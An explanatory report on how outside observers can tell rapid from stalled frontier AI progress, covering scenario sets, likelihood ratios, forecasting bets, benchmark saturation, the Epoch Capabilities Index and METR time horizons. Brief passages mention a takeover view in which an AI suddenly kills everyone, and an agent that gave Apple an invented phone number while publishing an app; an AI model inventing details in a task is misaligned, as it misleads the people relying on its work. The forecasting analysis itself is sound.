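# Observable Indicators of Rapid and Stalled AI Progress over Short Horizons

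## What rapid and stalled progress mean, and what an indicator can show

Indicators of AI progress are quantities that people outside the AI companies can observe and whose expected values depend on how fast AI is advancing. Scores on standard tests are the most direct kind. Others are company spending on data centres, the yields on those companies' bonds, revenue from AI products and the share of firms using them. Governments, investors and researchers follow these figures because the pace of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) matters for decisions with long lead times, such as those about power stations and labour law.

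In this report, a short horizon means anything from one quarter to about three years. Many of these figures are published late for that purpose, or would rise whether or not the models were getting better, although almost any of them would show over twenty years whether progress had been rapid or stalled.

### Four things that go by the name of progress

People use "AI progress" to mean the capability of the best models, the inputs that produce it (chips, electricity, researchers, capital), the use of AI by firms and households, or the effects of AI on output, jobs or science. These usually rise together, so they are easy to confuse.

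A technology's capability can change at a different pace from investment and adoption, as it did in aviation. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, uses the airliner as a historical parallel for a stall. The speed of passenger aircraft, the capability in this example, rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. Spending on aircraft and airports kept growing after 1960, passenger numbers grew for decades, and mass tourism came largely after airliners had stopped getting faster. Concorde later flew at about twice the speed of sound but carried a tiny share of the world's passengers. Ticket sales would have been a misleading indicator of aircraft speed in both cases.

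The Government Office for Science makes the same separations in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British policymakers. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on capability, adoption, labour displacement and other measures. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but adoption is about 1 in "Slow Burn" and about 3 in "Open Frontier", where cheap, freely downloadable models spread widely. The office also allows for high capability with low adoption, if law, organisation or culture gets in the way. Capability can even rise while inputs stay constant. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

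### Rapid, accelerating, slowing, stalled

In this report, progress means growth in frontier AI capability, regardless of spending and use. Progress is rapid while capability grows at or above its average rate since 2024, and it is also accelerating if the growth rate is rising. Progress is slowing when capability still grows but more slowly than that average, and it has stalled when capability has grown little or not at all for a year or more.

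The research group Epoch AI measures progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, in September 2024. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) is 20 points. On this scale, rapid progress means about 14 points a year or more. Models without the reasoning step improved by only 6 points a year, which would now count as slow. A gain of one or two points over a year would be hard to distinguish from no gain, because the 90% intervals around recent leading models' scores extend about three points in each direction.

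By this rule, the field has already had one stall or come very close to one. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the index, and Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of February 2024, scores 126.5. GPT-4 led for roughly a year. Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. An observer in February 2024 could have said correctly that the frontier had hardly moved for almost a year, but would have been badly wrong to expect another year like it. "Stalled" describes a past period, and the cause of the stall and its likely length are separate questions.

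The words have looser meanings in official scenario sets. The Government Office for Science groups its five futures by whether progress up to 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, and a third set, from the Forecasting Research Institute, runs from slow through moderate to rapid. In the British set, progress is fast even on the slowed path. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, and the lowest capability score still stands for systems "substantially more capable than those available today". None of the five futures includes a stall. The slowdown in the two slow futures begins only after 2028, and the leap in the fastest comes from 2029 onwards, so these futures give little reason to expect different capability readings in the one or two years after late 2026.

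The OECD paper does include a scenario in which progress stalls. It describes each scenario partly by a time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects a model to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. The horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every seven months, and the four scenarios differ in what happens to that doubling time.

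| Scenario in Hobbs and colleagues | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks at 50% success, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Airliner speed |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

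The days in the table are full 24-hour days, because the authors count a month as 43,830 minutes, so 24 days is 576 hours of expert work. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the accelerating case relatively arbitrary. That scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, and in 2034 if each were 3% faster.

Even the "Progress Stalls" scenario allows the time horizon to double once more, from an observed 137 minutes to about four hours, while existing systems continue to spread. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the Government Office for Science puts the horizon at 12 hours by February 2026. METR has revised its measure since the paper's cut-off date, so the comparison is rough, but the revision alone cannot explain a threefold gap. The figures rule out a plateau that began in 2025, but not a later one, and Hobbs and colleagues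 mention the possibility that systems advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off.

### Signs of progress and signs of belief in it

Neither body assigns probabilities to its scenarios, but the Government Office for Science asks its readers how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure.

What an indicator can show depends partly on its timing. Economists sort business-cycle statistics into leading indicators, which turn before the economy does (building permits), coincident indicators, which turn with it (industrial production), and lagging indicators, which turn after it (unemployment). For frontier AI capability, chip orders and data centre construction lead, because companies need the machines before they can train models on them. Test scores are roughly coincident, though outsiders usually get to test a model some months after its developer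 has finished training it. Revenue, adoption and employment lag. These labels depend on what one wants to predict. Revenue, for example, lags capability but may well lead any effect on jobs.

A leading indicator predicts a later quantity only while the link between the two holds. More data centres mean better models later if additional computing power still improves capability. In a technical stall it no longer does, so construction could keep rising for a year or two after the stall begins. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly allow that a stall with technical causes could coincide with high investment.

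Spending is direct evidence of what companies believe about AI progress, and only indirect evidence of progress itself. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five biggest-spending American companies would make $736 billion in capital expenditures over 2025 and 2026. They say this suggests that the companies expect larger AI systems to be profitable, but that it could also reflect the computing power needed to serve existing customers. Share prices, bond yields, expert forecasts and executives' statements are also evidence of belief, and the value of such evidence depends on what the believers know. A company that has seen the results of an unreleased model has private information, and its decision to spend more reveals some of it. An investor who has read the same benchmark charts as everyone else has no private information, so treating that investor's confidence as additional evidence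 would count the charts twice.

### How far a reading should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of a reading under one scenario divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds that someone held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds that they should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

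Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks rapid progress and a stall are equally likely, and that the large cloud companies then raise their spending again next quarter. If this had a probability of 90% under rapid progress and 80% under a stall, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The odds of rapid progress rise from 1:1 to 1.125:1, so its probability rises only from 50% to 53%. Suppose instead that within a year some model solves half the problems on a test where every current model scores under 5%, and that this had a probability of 60% under rapid progress and 10% under a stall. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 6:1 and the probability of rapid progress rises from 50% to 86%.

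People who start with different probabilities will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 6, a sceptic who gave rapid progress a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) moves to 60%, while an enthusiast moves from 80% to 96%.

The absence of an expected reading is also evidence. The probability that the cloud companies do not raise their spending is 10% under rapid progress and 20% under a stall. If they do not raise it, the ratio is one half, and the probability of rapid progress drops from 50% to 33%. Rising capital spending is thus weak evidence for rapid progress, while a fall would be fairly strong evidence against it, so much of the indicator's value comes from the quarters when spending does not rise.

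Weak evidence adds up only if its pieces are independent. About fifteen independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would match a single reading with a ratio of 6. Fifteen announcements by companies that watch the same rivals and buy the same chips are far from independent, so multiplying their ratios together would overstate the evidence.

A ratio compares two named scenarios. If the breakthrough on the hard test had a probability of 60% under rapid progress, 50% under slow progress and 10% under a stall, it would be strong evidence for rapid progress over a stall (a ratio of 6) but weak evidence for rapid progress over slow progress (1.2). Many arguments about whether AI has "hit a wall" go wrong because one side offers evidence against a stall when the other is claiming that progress has slowed. The probabilities have to come largely from judgement, because the record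 of modern frontier models covers only a few years and contains only one period of flat progress.

An indicator's usefulness over a short horizon depends on its separation, noise and delay. Separation is the difference between the readings expected under rapid progress and those expected under stalled progress. Noise is how much readings vary when the pace of progress has not changed, whether because of measurement error, release timing or a change in accounting. The likelihood ratio depends on both, since a large separation is of little use if the noise is larger. For example, the top ECI score should rise by 3.5 points in a quarter at a pace of 14 points a year, and not at all in a stall, but 3.5 points is about the distance from one leading model's estimated score to the edge of its 90% interval. Delay is the time between a change in the pace of progress and the first published figure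 that could reveal it. An annual survey of firms might separate the scenarios clearly but arrive too late for someone who has to decide by spring.

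## Why fast and slow scenarios look alike at first

In 2021 and 2025, people with sharply opposed views of AI met to look for near-term events on which their forecasts differed. The first search produced one small bet and the second produced nothing.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would transform the world, though neither expected a stall. Christiano expected a gradual build-up. He forecast that world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

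In a September 2021 chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected economic growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, with no intermediate stage. He granted that weaker systems would come before the decisive one, but thought they would leave little trace in economic statistics, because regulators would keep many of them out of use and because a system just short of a threshold often has almost no effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium was already close to doing so, but nobody got useful power from it.

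Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky would both forecast any ordinary year by extending current trends. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander concluded that their two worlds "look the same until you are dead". Yudkowsky thought some events were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a four-year doubling of the world economy or $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano did not expect that much spending on a single model either, but he gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. A bet on that could take two decades to settle, and Yudkowsky could hardly win it before the world was close to ending.

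Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest of six problems for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano had first said under 4% for the end of 2025. He explained on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds.

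Yudkowsky and Christiano kept score in bits, the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%, so a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won, Christiano would earn roughly an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome slightly more probability (92% against 84%). Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A commenter objected that this was far too large a shift for a question that neither had studied with care, and Christiano largely agreed.

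In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores. Each system earned 35 of 42 points by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). The organisers certified only Google DeepMind's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter under the bet reports that Christiano confirmed it.

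Christiano had written in advance that losing the bet would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The details of the result make it an even weaker sign of pace. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. So after more than three years, the one question on which the two disagreed gave weak evidence about how abrupt the change would be.

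### The workshop of July 2025

Two essays published in April 2025 illustrate a wider disagreement about the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades.

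In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. A joint essay followed, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland signed for the *AI 2027* side.

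Much of the essay turns on "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology and to spread gradually. They agree on four expectations for the period to 2029:

- AI systems could saturate every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports by 2027 or 2028.
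- At the end of 2029, AI systems may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 the world will look much as it did in 2025, with most people in work and AI unable to discover new science independently.

The two sides disagree about what comes later. In *Common Ground*, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI is 2030, Larsen's is 2033 and Lifland's is 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI Futures Project, the *AI 2027* team's organisation, also places the central dispute outside most short horizons. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* dates the start of a self-improvement loop to some time in the next 2 to 10 years.

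By October 2026 the first expectation was largely coming true. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a broad consensus that benchmarks are saturating rapidly, and lists five prominent ones that needed successors within two years. *Common Ground* had said that even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, might saturate. Leading models scored about 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

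Simple errors have persisted too, at least into the spring. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a small iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it. But the agent lost track of credentials it had already received and gave Apple an invented phone number, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing.

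The expectation about science is harder to check. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the test leaves out mathematics, where a proof can settle a question and AI systems had already reached gold level in 2025. The forecasts for early 2029 are still unresolved.

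None of this favours one camp, because both had predicted it, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

The essay ends by announcing joint work on metrics to distinguish the two futures, but it is unclear whether that work is still under way. Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped to start CRUX, a project that regularly tests agents on long, messy, real-world tasks such as the app, but no member of the *AI 2027* team signed its founding paper. A test to distinguish the two futures would need forecasts recorded in advance, and MINT Research reports that twelve coauthors recorded theirs before CRUX's research study. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would score a weak accept or better. Nine of eleven also expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors, which did not happen. But these forecasts all came from one team, which is now looking for collaborators who disagree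 with it.

CRUX is also a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. An agent that searches the web a year later will also find more help, so repeating a task does not give a clean comparison over time.

### Three curves

The similarity also has a mathematical side, which a made-up example makes visible. Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour today and that the horizon is doubling every 4 months. After t months, steady growth gives

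E = 2^(t/4) hours.

Now suppose that the current methods have a ceiling of K = 100 hours. The simplest curve that starts out exponential and levels off is the logistic, which here takes the form

L = E / (1 + (E − 1)/K).

While E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to 1 and L is almost equal to E. When E is much larger than K, L approaches K.

In the third curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in Hobbs and colleagues' accelerating scenario. The first doubling takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The first n doublings take a total of 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, and solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by any date.

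| Months from now | Steady, E | Ceiling at 100 hours, L | Accelerating | Steady ÷ ceiling | Accelerating ÷ steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.5 hours | 10 hours | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 39 hours | 415 hours | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 84 hours | 3.8 million hours | 6.1 | 7,400 |

METR has published a time horizon estimate with a 95% interval whose upper end is about four times its lower end. If the estimate sits in the middle of that interval on a ratio scale, the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The largest gap in the table after a year is between 7.5 and 10 hours. That is less than a factor of two, so an observer could not tell whether progress was about to level off or accelerate sharply.

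After two years, the accelerating curve is more than six times as high as the steady one. The levelling curve is still within a factor of 2 of the steady one, even though its pace of growth has dropped by about 40%, lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 6.6. The accelerating curve differs from the steady one by a factor of 2 after 17 months, while the levelling curve takes about 27 months to differ by that much.

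In this example, acceleration shows up before the ceiling does because it affects every doubling from the second onwards, while the ceiling has little effect until the horizon has risen a good part of the way to it. At 12 months, the ceiling has reduced the growth rate by only 7.5%. Other numbers can reverse the order. For example, with a ceiling of 10 hours, the gap would reach a factor of 2 after about 14 months.

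By this report's definition, the levelling curve has not stalled in the third year, when the horizon grows from 39 to 84 hours. It stalls in the fourth, when the horizon grows only from 84 to 98 hours. An observer who waited for a full year of little growth could not announce the stall until four years after the start, although the growth rate had been falling the whole time. In practice, even the two-year comparison requires tests with tasks that take people hundreds of hours, so the accelerating curve might exceed what the tests can measure.

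### Faster growth without infinity

The accelerating curve's doubling times add up to 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months, so it completes infinitely many doublings by month 40 and the horizon becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shows that growth whose rate keeps rising need not lead to a singularity, though people often assume it must. He distinguishes growth that is merely faster than exponential from "singular" growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

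Economists often model self-improving AI with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is capability and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Capability grows exponentially if r = 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date if r is even slightly above 1. The equation has no case between these because it uses a power of A. If dA/dt = A log A instead, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

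The middle case becomes much wider once the feedback comes in steps. An AI system helps to build its successor, the successor helps to build the next one, and each turn of the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period.
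- Capability grows without limit as the turns go on.

If every turn takes at least a fixed minimum time, such as a week for a training run, the first condition fails and a singularity is impossible, however large the gains per turn.

If a loop always lasts 4 months and each turn adds A² to a capability of A, then capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four turns. The doubling time shrinks from 4 months in the first turn to 2.5, then 1.4, then 0.7. There is no singularity, because only finitely many turns fit before any given date, but a chart of these doubling times would look like the approach to one. Ord therefore warns against inferring a singularity from doubling times that shrink towards zero.

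Whether accelerating growth ends in a singularity makes little difference to readings over a short horizon. Suppose that each doubling on the accelerating curve is one turn of the loop, and that no turn can take less than a month. The curves with and without this limit are identical until the fifteenth doubling, which begins almost 31 months in. At 36 months, the limited curve reaches about 580,000 hours and the unlimited one 3.8 million, both far beyond anything evaluators could measure. Acceleration over two years would therefore be evidence of rapid progress, but would give almost no information about whether growth ends in a singularity.

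### What keeps the early years similar

Real indicators also look alike in fast and slow scenarios for reasons unrelated to the shape of a curve. Data centre construction, for example, can outlast the progress that prompted it because companies plan far ahead. In mid-2026, a Goldman Sachs banker said that prospective tenants were prioritising sites that could open in 2027 or 2028, according to MINT Research.

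The use of AI changes slowly in all four scenarios. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that barriers to adoption determine how fast a technology changes the economy. *AI 2027* also predicts gradual adoption until strong AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep capable systems from showing up in economic statistics at all. If progress stalled, firms would keep finding uses for existing models. Revenue and adoption can therefore rise for several years in all four cases.

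The feedback from AI to AI research, which would drive the fastest scenarios, also starts small. *Common Ground* gives the reason: when AI automates one part of research, the remaining parts hold up the whole. Suppose that the parts follow one another, and that AI does a share s of the work in no time at all while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s).

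If automated work takes no time, automating a quarter of research speeds it up by a factor of 1.33. If research speed alone set the pace of progress, a 4-month doubling time would shorten to 3 months, and a 1-hour horizon would reach 16 hours after a year instead of 8. That difference is at the edge of what could be detected given METR's interval, and the true effect would be smaller because progress also depends on computing power. With 90% of the work automated, the factor is 10, and with 99% it is 100, so most of the possible speed-up comes from the last tenth of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because of bottlenecks outside the laboratory, but they have written that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

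Yudkowsky makes a stronger version of the point with nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, the number of neutrons is multiplied by some factor each generation. The reaction dies out if the factor is 0.999 and grows without limit if it is 1.001. The two cases differ by 2% after 10 generations and by a factor of several hundred million after 10,000. Alexander doubts that the comparison fits, since nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. He argues that any system that can reliably improve itself at all is already past the threshold, and that the open question is how long each improvement takes. If he is right, the early effects of feedback should be small but growing and in principle measurable, whereas on Yudkowsky's view they could stay negligible until very late.

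### Shared habits or shared implications

All this assumes that the near-term forecasts agree because the theories behind them imply the same near future. But the people in these exchanges read the same charts and tend to extend straight lines, so they may have extrapolated the trend without using their theories.

The Olympiad bet is a small test of this suspicion. Christiano remarked that theorem proving had practically no trend to extrapolate, and the two men disagreed from the start, first by a factor of 4 (4% against 16%) and then by a factor of 2 after Christiano had looked at the problems. This is what one would expect if shared trend lines had produced some of the agreement elsewhere. Both men still thought gold unlikely, and their agreement on that did not make their forecasts accurate. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had also expected slower progress. In a thread quoted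 in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he recalled that in 2021 he had forecast a score of only 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems.

The dates in *Common Ground* give a second reason for doubt. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the median dates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. *Common Ground* says the three agree "only barely" that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed to that in April, when his median was 2028. The theory that automated research leads to an explosion had not changed in those seven months, only the expected dates, so this part of the agreement depended on when the group happened to meet.

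Some growth curves are hard to tell apart early on for purely mathematical reasons. If progress has a distant ceiling or accelerates mildly, the first year's measurements are almost the same as under steady growth. A theory with a nearby ceiling would be easier to test. In the stall scenario of Hobbs and colleagues, the horizon doubles once more and then stops. With a 4-month doubling time, it would fall behind steady growth by a factor of 2 after only 8 months. Kapoor and Narayanan expect benchmarks to saturate quickly and the limits to appear instead in unreliable behaviour and slow adoption, so capability scores are a poor way to distinguish their theory from that of *AI 2027*.

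The essay's wording leaves more room for disagreement than its tone suggests. Most of its shared statements say that something is possible, or that nobody would be very surprised by it, and people can agree with that while holding quite different probabilities. For booking flights, the *AI 2027* team thinks AI will plausibly overcome its unreliability within five years and probably within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side gives reliable flight booking a 40% chance by the end of 2028 and the other gives it 10%. Success by then would favor the first side by a likelihood ratio of 4, yet all five signatories could still say today that failure would not surprise them.

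## Benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons

A model's score on a benchmark is usually the share of questions or tasks it gets right. A single benchmark is a poor gauge of pace because its score does not rise evenly when capability does. Hard problems yield almost nothing until models come within reach of them. Scores then climb quickly and finally run out of room. Statisticians describe this S-shape with the logistic function:

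score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is large when the questions are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

If α is 2 and capability rises by one unit a year, starting two units below the test's difficulty, the yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Someone who watched only this test would report a breakthrough in the second and third years and a stall in the fifth, although capability rose at a constant pace. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual remedy, a harder test. The new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the trend line has to start over.

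### Two short lives

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games mentioned earlier, went through most of this curve in half a year. The best score was 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% at the start of September. It rose by 7 percentage points a month in the first period and 24 in the second, so the pace seemed to triple. The log odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), equal α(C − D), so they rise linearly with capability. They went from −5.3 to −0.8 to 0.5, or about one unit a month in both periods. Three scores cannot establish that progress was steady, but the shape of the curve is enough to explain the apparent tripling.

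The September result also shows how much scores depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to the model and carries out its moves. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% on a non-standard harness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, while the other lets the model keep it. Switching harnesses raises the score by 6.4 units in log odds, more than the 5.8 units gained between March and September. Log odds exaggerate differences close to 100%, so the exact figure means little. But a chart that put the 99.9% next to July's 30% would make a change of software look like a change in the model. Rival developers cannot use the second harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

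The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Nearly all the improvement came within a few months of 2026, and the tier can no longer measure further progress.

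### Joining the tests together

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the same equation to many tests at once. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced them all. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

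A small invented example shows why. Two tests both have a slope of 2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0.

- Model P scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability is 0.
- Model Q scores 88% on the easier test. The log odds are 2, and dividing by the slope gives a capability of 1.
- Q also scores 50% on the harder test, so that test has a difficulty of 1.
- Model R has taken only the harder test and scores 88%, so its capability is 2.

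P and R have no test in common, yet R comes out two units ahead of P. The equation predicts that R would score 98% on the easier test. In the real fit, the slopes are also unknown, and a computer estimates all the unknowns together.

The scores determine only the differences between C and D, so Epoch AI fixes the zero point and unit size by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. The table shows the highest score to date from Epoch AI's list of models. The last row comes from Epoch AI's separate page on GPT-6 Astra.

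| Date | Leading model | ECI | Gain over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| End of December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| End of June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 17.5 |
| End of December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| End of June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.0 |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 17 |

Since the end of 2024 the yearly gain has ranged from about 12 to 17.5 points. Someone who compared only the December figures would see a slowdown, and someone who looked at the last three rows would see a recovery. The frontier moves only when a company releases a model, so a yearly gain can be a few points too high or too low without any change of pace. In November two newer models took the top places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

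The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and use it because it is simple. The resulting errors are systematic. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models do the reverse. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman found, in an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that models that score well in one field tend to score well in others, so the assumption is still a fair approximation. It would fail if progress continued in mathematics but stopped everywhere else, because the index would average the two.

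Gregory Lewis raises a deeper objection in *General capability* (2026) by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps. People also write new benchmarks to challenge current models, so the measure changes along with what it measures. Epoch AI replies in part that the scale is linear in theory and that relative changes in slope are meaningful, though it grants that other quantities may not be linear in ECI points.

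Lewis's objection matters more when the index is used to distinguish steady from accelerating growth than when it is used to distinguish growth from a stall. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another can make steady growth look like acceleration, or the reverse. But a better model still gets a higher number however the scale is stretched, so growth cannot look like a standstill.

### From human hours to a time horizon

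METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in human working time instead of an arbitrary unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The original test combined three sets of tasks, ranging from one-step jobs that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert a full day.

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, currently six. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

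p = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t)),

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% time horizon. This is the benchmark equation again, with human time in place of difficulty. Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the AI scores themselves, while METR measures it on people.

With invented values of H = 4 hours and β = 0.6, the model succeeds at 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 48 minutes. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths reflect the time needed by someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, because the human testers know nothing about the code beforehand.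 Someone who works with the code every day would be faster.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
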